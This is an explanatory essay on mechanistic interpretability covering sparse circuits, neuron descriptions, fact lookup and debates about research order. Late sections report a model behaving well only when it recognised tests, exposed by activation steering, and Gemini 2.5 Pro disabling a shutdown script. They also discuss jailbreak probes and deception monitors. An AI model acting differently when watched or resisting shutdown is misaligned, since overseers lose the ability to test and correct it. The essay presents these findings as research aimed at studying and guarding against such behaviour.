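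This is about as complete as an explanation of a circuit gets. It includes every weight, and removing the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and making the weights sparser at a fixed size lowers ability further. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task worked less well.

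Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and found evidence that the pruned circuits can differ from what the full model does. An algorithm that searches for the smallest circuit with a low loss can select one that doesn't use the model's own method. At least one circuit passed a harder test, though. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did start to leave out the second bracket.

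It is harder to say whether sparse connections made the individual units clearer. Only some of the nodes in the quotation circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though less than in ordinary models. Since the training limited activations as well as weights, any gain in clarity can't be attributed to sparse weights alone. But Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights let a model keep more activations without its features becoming polysemantic, which suggests that the connections helped. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* makes the stronger claim that people can understand even single weights over the whole training distribution.

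The benefit also depended on the task. The two neurons and two attention coordinates at the centre of the quotation circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses nine of them. Someone who started from those units without a task in mind might well find the circuit by following their edges. The main units of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and parts omitted from the simplified diagram add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without first choosing the task.

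## Is understanding every unit enough to understand the circuit?

Someone who knew exactly which inputs activate each unit in a network might still not know the circuit. For example, unit 1 might detect plural nouns, with units 2 and 3 active whenever unit 1 is. Unit 3 could get its signal directly from unit 1 or from unit 2. The same three descriptions would be correct for every input in both cases, but silencing unit 2 would also silence unit 3 only in the second case.

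In an artificial network, anyone can settle this by looking at the weights. Descriptions and weights together might therefore be enough if the descriptions are good and good descriptions make the weights readable, but researchers have had trouble with both conditions.

### Describing 307,200 neurons

OpenAI made the largest early attempt to describe units in bulk. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains the procedure.

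1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts, each 64 tokens long, in which the neuron was most active, and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some other excerpts, and guesses how active the neuron is at each token.
3. The correlation between the guesses and the real activations is the description's score.

More than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

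Even the high scores were weak evidence. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions of 300 of the neurons that had scored 0.8 or more. The neurons activated 64% of the time on sentences written to include words that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the text that activated them fitted the descriptions. A neuron for "days of the week" failed to activate on "Thursday" but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't predict a better result.

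The scoring method explains much of this. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's guesses were compared with the real activations on ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

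so the test would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time. EleutherAI, a research group, describes the same bias with a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it covers all the text that activates the feature, and this kind of scoring does little to penalise the excess.

Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions, on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", to test whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. They found no evidence that it does. The test is demanding, since a network may represent a year across many neurons, but the descriptions would need to pass it to be useful for editing the model.

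These descriptions also don't establish a neuron's role. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences. *ADAG* (2026), a method for labelling attribution graphs, therefore has a language model write two descriptions of each unit, one of the text that activates it and one of the continuations it promotes or suppresses. The second description depends on the set of prompts, so someone has to choose a task before the model can write it.

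### Songs, dates and coat pockets

Two years before OpenAI's project, researchers at Google had found another weakness in descriptions based on the strongest examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from 2018, and looked at the ones that most activated a given neuron in the last layer.

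The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what various songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, such as 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one of these collections would have had a clear description of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

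Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to geometry. Sentences with similar content lie close together in BERT's activation space, and each collection occupies its own region, so a simple classifier can tell which collection a sentence came from. The most extreme sentences of a collection in any direction will tend to be close together, and therefore similar. This would produce patterns even in directions the model doesn't use. When the researchers tried random directions instead of neurons, the annotators found patterns about as often (82%).

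In the study, a "neuron" is a coordinate of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, not one of the MLP's hidden neurons. The result is therefore weaker evidence against MLP neurons than against describing any unit from its top examples in a single collection of text.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

Newer methods can give a neuron more than one description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list everything that a neuron's top examples might have in common. Other models then split the list into separate conditions, group similar ones, and rewrite each group's description several times, using its score as feedback. In the layers studied, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B needed about five descriptions on average, and neurons in two smaller models needed between two and three. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10, to between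 0.39 and 0.66.

A neuron with a good score can still have further meanings. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into simpler parts, includes a neuron from a small Gemma model that scored 0.93 before splitting. That neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and the method divided it into 24 parts.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for a neuron's meanings in its weights. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ by the unembedding $U$ gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. If a few tokens stand out sharply, the neuron probably has a clear meaning. Kurtosis measures how sharply they stand out:

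$$\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the numbers and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Numbers that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. A vocabulary of 100 tokens in which one token gets 10 and the rest get 0 has a kurtosis of 98.

The method, called ROTATE, searches for a vector $\mathbf{v}$ near $\mathbf{w}$ that has a high kurtosis, by minimising

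$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{v}U)\big) + 1 - \cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much kurtosis counts against closeness to the original neuron. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. The search needs no text, although the researchers did use activating examples to describe the directions it found. Removing one such direction from a neuron's input weights nearly silenced the neuron on the inputs matched to that direction and barely changed its response to others.

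To test how much of a neuron's behaviour the directions cover, Avrahamy and colleagues took texts that strongly activated it and had a language model choose the right description from five. It succeeded 49–60% of the time, against 36–49% for descriptions based on SAE features and 20% for guessing. They also combined the directions into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with the best earlier ones, which language models had written from top examples. The new descriptions were better in 63–69% of comparisons on texts that ranked between 100th and 500th for activation. On the texts with the strongest activation, they nearly tied with descriptions from another, simpler method that used top examples. This fits the worry about top examples, which seem to lead to descriptions that capture a neuron's strongest activations fairly well but its weaker ones poorly.

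### Fifteen hundred athletes

In December 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda published Fact Finding, a project that challenged the second assumption, that good descriptions make the weights readable. The team gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The model usually can't answer from "Michael" or "Jordan" alone, so it has to combine the two names.

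The researchers began by finding the circuit, and its outline was clear.

1. The first two attention layers bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the model adds the vectors for the two names.
2. Five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Heads in later layers attend from "of" to "Jordan" and raise the logit of the sport.

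Most other parts of the early layers turned out to be unnecessary. The five MLPs, given only the sum of the two names, identified the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered list of athletes. The remaining task was to explain how roughly 50,000 neurons do the second step.

The simplest possibility was that some neurons detect both names at once and write the sport directly. One way to check whether a neuron combines two names is to compute

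$$\Delta = f(\text{Michael Jordan}) - f(\text{Michael Smith}) - f(\text{Keith Jordan}) + f(\text{Keith Smith})$$

where $f$ is the neuron's response. If the neuron merely adds something for each name, everything cancels and $\Delta$ is zero. If it activates only for the full name "Michael Jordan", $\Delta$ is positive. The researchers found that the neurons writing most directly to the sport already had a substantial effect of this kind in their inputs, before their own nonlinear function. A neuron that read only the sum of two name vectors couldn't have that, so earlier neurons must have started combining the names.

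The researchers then considered a two-stage process. The first MLPs might give every full name an arbitrary vector, like a catalogue number, and the later ones might look up the sport for each number. An arbitrary number carries no information about sport, so a classifier for sport should do no better than chance halfway through. Its accuracy instead rose steadily from layer to layer, which ruled out the pure version of this process. A looser version may be partly true, but they found no way to prove or refute it.

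After six or seven months of full-time work, the researchers essentially gave up on interpreting the neurons and came to think that there may be little to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a network work out what George Brett plays. A network that memorises such facts doesn't need the intermediate steps that it would have to represent if it followed a general rule. The researchers also trained tiny networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and these were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew all of the data.

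Learned features might not have helped either. The team hadn't tried sparse autoencoders, but expected them to find features such as "first name is Michael", "surname is Jordan" and "plays basketball". These features would correctly describe the computation's inputs and output, but if each feature is spread over many neurons, they wouldn't explain how the weights get from the names to the sport. If this untested prediction is right, the premise that readable units make the weights readable fails in at least one place where networks do much of their computation.

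The researchers recommend treating these layers as a lookup table and understanding only what goes in and what comes out. They expect the more interesting computations to happen in later layers, which use the retrieved facts. Interpretability researchers already treat the token embedding as a lookup table and accept that they can't explain why "cat" has the vector it has.

This seems a reasonable way to study those later circuits, though it has drawbacks. The conclusion is based on one kind of fact, and 1,500 athletes are few enough that many different arrangements of 50,000 neurons could store the facts about them. It is also hard to check that you have found everything in the table if you don't know how it works. The researchers suggest measuring how much of the model's performance the known facts account for. This would reveal a large gap, but probably not a single stored fact that matters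 only in rare cases.

Later layers do look more tractable. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. For example, suppose one mechanism adds 2 to the logit of every country and another adds 2 to every word connected with the Colosseum. "France" and "Rome" each get 2, while "Italy" gets 4. Neither mechanism alone singles out the answer, but someone who had described both and knew that the model adds their outputs would understand why it answers "Italy".

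### Cats as subject

Addition isn't always enough. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that a network that simply added one vector per digit would represent the lists 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 identically, because they contain the same digits. The network could instead have a separate unit for every pairing of a digit with a position, but doing the same for language would take 100,000 units to cover 10,000 words in ten grammatical positions.

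McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks build such pairs by a rule. In their account every word, or filler, has a vector $\mathbf{f}$, and every position, or role, has a vector $\mathbf{r}$. The network represents a sentence approximately as

$$\mathbf{E} = W\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i\Big) + \mathbf{b}$$

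where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ reshape the result.

Let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" be (0, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb and the reshaping, the two sentences become

$$\text{cats chase dogs} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

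A later layer can recover the subject word by multiplying either matrix by the subject vector and halving the result. The first matrix gives (1, 0), which is "cats", and the second gives (0, 1), which is "dogs". The same operation works for any word, including one that has never been a subject.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the representations of seven large language models. When they replaced the real representations with the equation's output, the models' behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit a sentence's representation. After they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as though the lawyer were the clever one. An equation fitted only to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject still worked on sentences in which it was. That result is the best evidence against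 a separate unit for each pairing of word and role, because separate units would have nothing connecting "scientist as subject" to "scientist as object".

An analyst who described learned features one at a time might accurately identify "cats as subject", "dogs as subject" and so on, but still not know the rule that generates the list. The list wouldn't help with a pair they hadn't seen. But the method is algorithm-first, like DAS, because a researcher has to propose the fillers and roles before fitting the equation.

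### Worms, flies and Donkey Kong

Biologists have tried to explain nervous systems using different combinations of wiring maps and recordings of neural activity. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can derive the worm's full behaviour from that map.

The map records which neurons touch, but mostly not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. It also leaves out the chemical signals that spread between neurons outside the mapped connections. In 2023 Randi and others stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time while recording from the rest, and the signals often didn't travel as expected from the anatomy. Knowing a circuit's wiring is not enough to understand the circuit when the properties of its units are unknown. This is weak evidence about artificial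 networks, though, because the size and sign of every weight are known and no signal travels outside the connections.

Work on fruit flies has been more encouraging. In 2024 Lappalainen and others built a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 64 types of cell connected as in the real fly. The strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells were unknown, so the researchers set them by training the model to detect motion in videos. They used no recordings from real neurons, yet the responses of the model's cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The wiring and a good guess about the task were enough to predict what many individual units respond to. The OpenAI team worked in the opposite direction when it studied curve detectors.

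Knowing a network's wiring and task isn't always enough to predict its activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied this in theory, using pairs of simulated networks with the same wiring but different properties in their individual neurons. Training the second network on the first one's task often left it with quite different activity. Recordings from a small subset of neurons were enough to correct this, and the number needed depended more on how many independent patterns the activity contained than on the size of the network.

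In an artificial network, anyone can run the model and record every activation, so nobody needs to predict a neuron's response from the wiring. The Fact Finding researchers had everything that the fly's modellers lacked, as well as an exact simulation, but still couldn't explain the lookup.

A 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording offers a closer comparison. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and games consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The chip has 3,510 transistors, each a simple switch that engineers understand completely, and its wiring is known.

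Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Each of these does some general job, such as part of an addition, that happened to be indispensable only to that game, so it would be a mistake to call one a Donkey Kong transistor. The activity of other transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct connection with brightness. It is a similar mistake to label a head a "backup name mover" when it also copies digits, or to describe neuron 221 as a detector of questions about songs.

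The comparison is unfair to interpretability research in two ways. Jonas and Kording mostly removed single parts or looked for correlations, whereas interpretability researchers can also use activation patching, including on many units at once. More importantly, Donkey Kong is a program stored in memory, not in the processor. The same transistors would run any other program, so no study of the chip alone could have found the game. A language model's weights store what it learns in training, so it is more reasonable to look for a unit that serves one particular behaviour.

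## In what order should a research programme work?

Researchers keep using descriptions of units to correct accounts of circuits, and vice versa, but a group with limited time still has to choose which to study first. The groups that have explained their choice disagree, partly about how easily researchers fool themselves and partly about what the research is for.

### Superposition first

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that his group at Anthropic had chosen to solve superposition first, so that they could separate a model's features and trace the small circuits between them, and then build larger explanations on that foundation. He admitted that this was in many ways a strange decision. People want to know whether a model will lie to them, and studying tiny parts without any theory of the whole is a roundabout way to find out.

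His reason was that people who search from the top down can easily find support for a mistaken idea. Suppose someone suspects that a certain layer of an image classifier detects dog heads. They train a linear probe on the layer's activations, and it picks out dog heads accurately. But the layer may contain only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which the next layer combines into a dog-head detector.

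Let $s$, $f$ and $e$ be 1 when the layer detects a snout, fur or eyes, and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs "dog head" whenever $s + f + e$ exceeds 2.5 will nearly always be right. Patching may not expose the mistake either. If the next layer's detector computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + f + e - 2)$, then moving the activation for a picture of a car along the probe's direction, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), switches the detector on. A researcher would have to examine the three units separately to learn that this layer hasn't yet combined the parts.

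Olah didn't expect researchers to work at this level forever. Mathematicians rarely reason from axioms and programmers rarely think in machine instructions, but both can go back to them to check a claim. He hoped that larger structures would eventually make millions of features manageable. In vision models, for example, many features come in families like the curve detectors, which differ only in orientation. In networks with separate branches, related neurons tended to gather in the same branch.

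Superposition probably hides this kind of organisation in language models. Unrelated features interfere least with each other, so a network does best to pack them together. If so, researchers have to separate the features before they can see how the network organises them, which is a reason to work in that order even if the dog-head argument fails.

He also conceded that a theory of small parts doesn't have to come before a theory of large ones, since people studied heredity before anyone knew that DNA was responsible for it. The theory of small parts can come later and explain where the larger one fails, much as molecular physics explains why the ideal gas law fails when a gas condenses. In interpretability, for example, the researchers who first measured how language models improve with scale reported a bump in their training curves. Other researchers later described induction heads, which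 are the likely cause.

Given the concession, the argument instead supports the claim that someone can discover a real regularity without knowing the units beneath it. Without that knowledge, though, they will find it harder to tell real regularities from illusory ones, or to know when the real ones will break down.

Anthropic's researchers have followed this order in some of their work, although they didn't wait for a full solution to superposition. For their 2025 attribution graphs, they identified features before tracing circuits, and in 2026 Turner, Wu and Batson were still calling for better units.

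### Decompose, describe, validate, repeat

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brings together the views of 29 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups. It divides reverse engineering into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. The steps begin with the parts, as in units-first work, but the paper presents them as a loop. When a description fails a test, researchers can revise either the description or the decomposition. Published papers usually report only the description that survived, so readers don't see the earlier rounds.

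The alternative is to begin with a concept and search for the part of the network that represents it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this can find only what someone thought to look for. For example, researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The transformer learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. People would probably do the task by carrying digits, and a search for carried digits would have missed the transformer's method.

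They have similar doubts about choosing a task before looking for a circuit. Miller and others found in 2024 that a circuit can match the model's average performance on a task but do badly on individual examples. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two sentences, and the circuit gives 6 on one and 2 on the other. Both average 4, so a score based on averages is perfect, although the circuit is off by 50% on each sentence. The "task" may also be two tasks that look alike only to the person who chose them. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to study, which makes the method look more widely useful than it is.

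Researchers who start with the units still have to think about tasks. In another 2024 study, Kissane and others found that autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally had no good features for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on conversations did. Anyone who trains an autoencoder therefore has to choose text that includes the behaviours they may later want to study.

Some of the review's contributors have since worked on the decomposition step. The parameter decomposition method that Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026 identifies units and tests their causal roles as parts of the same procedure.

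### Starting from the task

In top-down work, researchers start with a property that people care about, such as honesty, and look for a direction in activation space that tracks it. They can then monitor or change the property without tracing a circuit. Zou and others named this approach representation engineering in 2023.

A team at Google DeepMind adopted a similar order of work after trying others. Its members first studied a circuit in Fact Finding, then spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether those autoencoders helped with the practical task of recognising when a user wants help to do harm.

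The researchers compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller language models. Ordinary linear probes used the model's activations, while sparse probes used a few autoencoder features. They expected the sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts. A second set of about 3,850 contained new kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) and prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

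The linear probes were almost perfect on both sets. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they worked on new prompts of a familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

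This is a bad result for the autoencoders, but it doesn't show that the linear probe found a unit. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and that the probe may combine many other concepts. As in the dog-head case, the probe would then work well even though nothing in the layer corresponds to its label.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. A probe could have learned these differences instead of intent, so the researchers removed them before comparing the probes. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well as autoencoders could.

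The team gave autoencoders a lower priority and, at the end of 2025, explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends that researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable version of it in current models, and try the simplest methods first, building something more complicated only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reported that his team had found autoencoders good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

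His main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour at all in their existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. To weaken this recognition, the researchers compared its activations on two prompts, roughly "you are in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference:

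$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{test}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{real}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With this correction the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers needed neither a circuit nor a list of units, and a direction from a single pair of prompts did at least as well as autoencoder features. They did have to consider whether the bad behaviour was a side effect of the steering, because $\mathbf{v}$ contains everything that differs between the two prompts.

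Some problems can be solved without access to the model's activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, Google DeepMind's team read its written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the task, and the model then always complied.

Google DeepMind's team and Olah also disagree about how rigorous it is to study a model's internals. Olah thinks that a full account of a small circuit lets researchers determine whether a statement about it is true. The team used to think that studying a model's internals was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, but no longer does, because both kinds of evidence can mislead. The history of the indirect-object circuit partly supports the team, since researchers misdescribed one of the circuit's signals, but further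 work on the model's internals corrected the mistake.

Their results also come mostly from tasks where the concept is already known, which suit probes and steering. These results don't show that better units would be useless, and the team still regards complete reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several. It wants results within about ten years, so it has reason to favour methods that work now.

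Anthropic now works in more than one order. Jack Lindsey's team there, which did the work on Sonnet, often starts with a puzzling behaviour and explores it with whatever tools seem useful. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but is wary of letting them direct the research. In 2026 Engels, who works with the Google DeepMind team, described wanting to discover unexpected behaviours in models during deployment or training and find their causes, so that team still seems to start from behaviour.

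### What different goals require

Some of this disagreement disappears once the goal is clear. Circuit-first work is well suited to explaining one mechanism, such as how a model chooses between "is" and "are". Researchers need to identify possible units wherever the mechanism might be, but they need to describe only the units that turn out to matter.

Claims that something is absent are much harder to prove. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. However many honest circuits researchers found, a single deceptive one elsewhere in the network would disprove that claim. They argued that with a list of every feature, researchers could check the whole network instead of only the parts they had studied.

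The best argument for starting with the units is that researchers would need to identify all of a model's features to show that those for deception take no part in particular circuits, such as the ones that determine what the model says about its own actions. They would then have to recognise the relevant features and trace their connections. This would be more useful than looking through the list for a feature labelled "deception", because any model that can discuss a spy novel has to represent deception.

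A nearly complete list of features may not help much. If a model has a million features, a list of 99% of them still leaves out 10,000, and the dangerous ones are probably rare and therefore easy to miss. Even a complete list of separate words and grammatical roles wouldn't contain all the combinations a network can build from them. Elhage and colleagues called the list a significant step towards such claims, which seems right.

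Some claims about absence follow from the architecture and don't need a list. For example, no circuit in GPT-2 uses a later word to predict an earlier one, because its attention heads can't attend to later words. But very few of the questions people ask about safety can be answered this way.

Monitoring requires much less than either of these goals. A monitor has to give a reliable warning, which it can do without identifying the model's own units. Sharkey and colleagues note that a signal for deception might be useful even if it doesn't distinguish between a model that is recognising deception and one that is deceiving someone. It would raise false alarms when the model read a spy novel, but people could investigate those. It therefore makes sense to begin with labelled examples and a linear probe, and to study the units if the probe fails on unfamiliar inputs. Learned features may be more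 useful for monitoring dangers that nobody has thought of, because there are no examples to label.

The right order for editing depends on whether researchers already know what they want to change. Those who edited Sonnet knew this, so they could find a direction first and check the consequences afterwards. The person who corrected the classifier of professors and nurses had to understand its features first to learn what to change. Precise edits also require more knowledge than rough ones, as the two possible locations for "A or B" in the XOR network showed.

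### The cost of describing every neuron

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 of them for subject-verb agreement. Someone who traces the circuit first therefore has to describe only about 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons.

The saving shrinks as researchers study more behaviours. Suppose each behaviour uses 200 neurons chosen at random from the $N$ in the model. After $k$ behaviours, the expected number of different neurons to describe is

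$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{200}{N}\right)^k\right)$$

Real circuits aren't random, and many probably share neurons that do general work. The last column of the table is for circuits that all contain the same 100 neurons, with each circuit's other 100 chosen at random.

| Behaviours studied | Neurons to describe, all chosen at random | Neurons to describe, half of each circuit shared |
|---|---|---|
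| 1 | 200 (0.04%) | 200 (0.04%) |
| 100 | 19,600 (4%) | 10,000 (2%) |
| 1,000 | 162,000 (35%) | 90,000 (20%) |
| 10,000 | 453,000 (99%) | 407,000 (89%) |

If each behaviour's circuit is a random set of neurons, half of the neurons need descriptions after about 1,600 behaviours. The exact number doesn't mean much, since other behaviours may need far larger or smaller circuits than subject-verb agreement. But starting with circuits saves a group nearly all of the work of describing neurons if it wants to explain a handful of behaviours, and very little if it wants to explain most of what a language model does.

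Tracing the circuit first also has a drawback that the table leaves out, because researchers see only the neurons that matter for behaviours they chose. Some of the field's more interesting findings came from broader searches. For example, researchers using autoencoders to study why models make things up found features that seemed to indicate whether the model had any information about a person or place. Changing these features made the model invent answers it would normally have declined to give, or decline to answer simple questions. The researchers hadn't set out to find such a signal, so they couldn't have started by tracing its circuit.

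A narrow task can also produce a narrow description, as it did for the "backup name mover". Researchers can reduce this risk by checking how the few units they find behave on ordinary text, which takes much less work than describing every unit.

Llama 3.1 8B already has 917,504 automated neuron descriptions, two for each neuron, and anyone studying the instruction-tuned version can look them up with almost no effort. For this model, then, whether researchers start with neurons or circuits no longer makes much difference to the work of getting a first description.

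Careful checking still takes a long time. If a person needed ten minutes to test what one neuron does, 200 neurons would take about 33 hours. All 458,752 would take about 76,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. The errors in even the highest-scoring descriptions for GPT-2 XL suggest that such checks are necessary. A sensible compromise is to describe every unit quickly, use those descriptions to search for unexpected behaviour, and reserve careful checks for units in circuits that matter.

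Tracing the circuit first saves less work with learned features, because researchers have to train the autoencoder before they can trace anything. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the dictionary for a layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself. Tracing first reduces the number of features to describe, but not the work of training the autoencoder.

### A working loop

Suppose a team wants to know why a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. The team could work as follows.

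1. Write down the question and a result that would count against the first guess. Then try cheap methods, such as replacing "kill" with "stop". If that ends the refusals and the team only needs better wording, it can finish here. If no possible result would count against the guess, it needs a clearer question.
2. Choose provisional units and check that they preserve the behaviour. With autoencoder features, the team can replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and see whether it still refuses the same requests. If it doesn't, or if error nodes carry most of the effect, the team should retrain the autoencoder on conversations or try other units.
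3. Trace a circuit on some of the prompts and test it on the others, one prompt at a time. If the refusals survive when the circuit is gone, the search has missed something and should continue. If the circuit is right only on average, the team may have combined two kinds of refusal and should return to step 1 to separate them. If the circuit needs 100,000 connections, the team should return to step 2 and look for better units.
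4. Describe the units in the circuit, using ordinary text as well as the test prompts, and look at what uses their output. If a unit labelled "violence" strongly promotes words about programming, the label is probably incomplete. If the unit has several unrelated uses that the circuit needs to keep apart, the team should go back to step 2 and divide it.
5. Predict something that played no part in building the explanation. If the "violence" unit is responsible, weakening it should end the mistaken refusals, and the model should also refuse other harmless requests that activate the unit. If the expected units are involved but respond in an unexpected way, their descriptions need work, so the team should return to step 4. If the behaviour depends on other units, it should return to step 3. If a rival explanation makes the same predictions, the team needs an input on which the two differ.
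6. Before making a wider claim, test new topics, languages and kinds of request, and measure how much of the behaviour remains unexplained. If the explanation fails on Spanish prompts, the team can limit its claim to English or trace the circuit again with Spanish examples. If it wants to claim that nothing else in the model causes mistaken refusals, it has to go back to step 2 and identify units throughout the model, including those outside every circuit it has traced.
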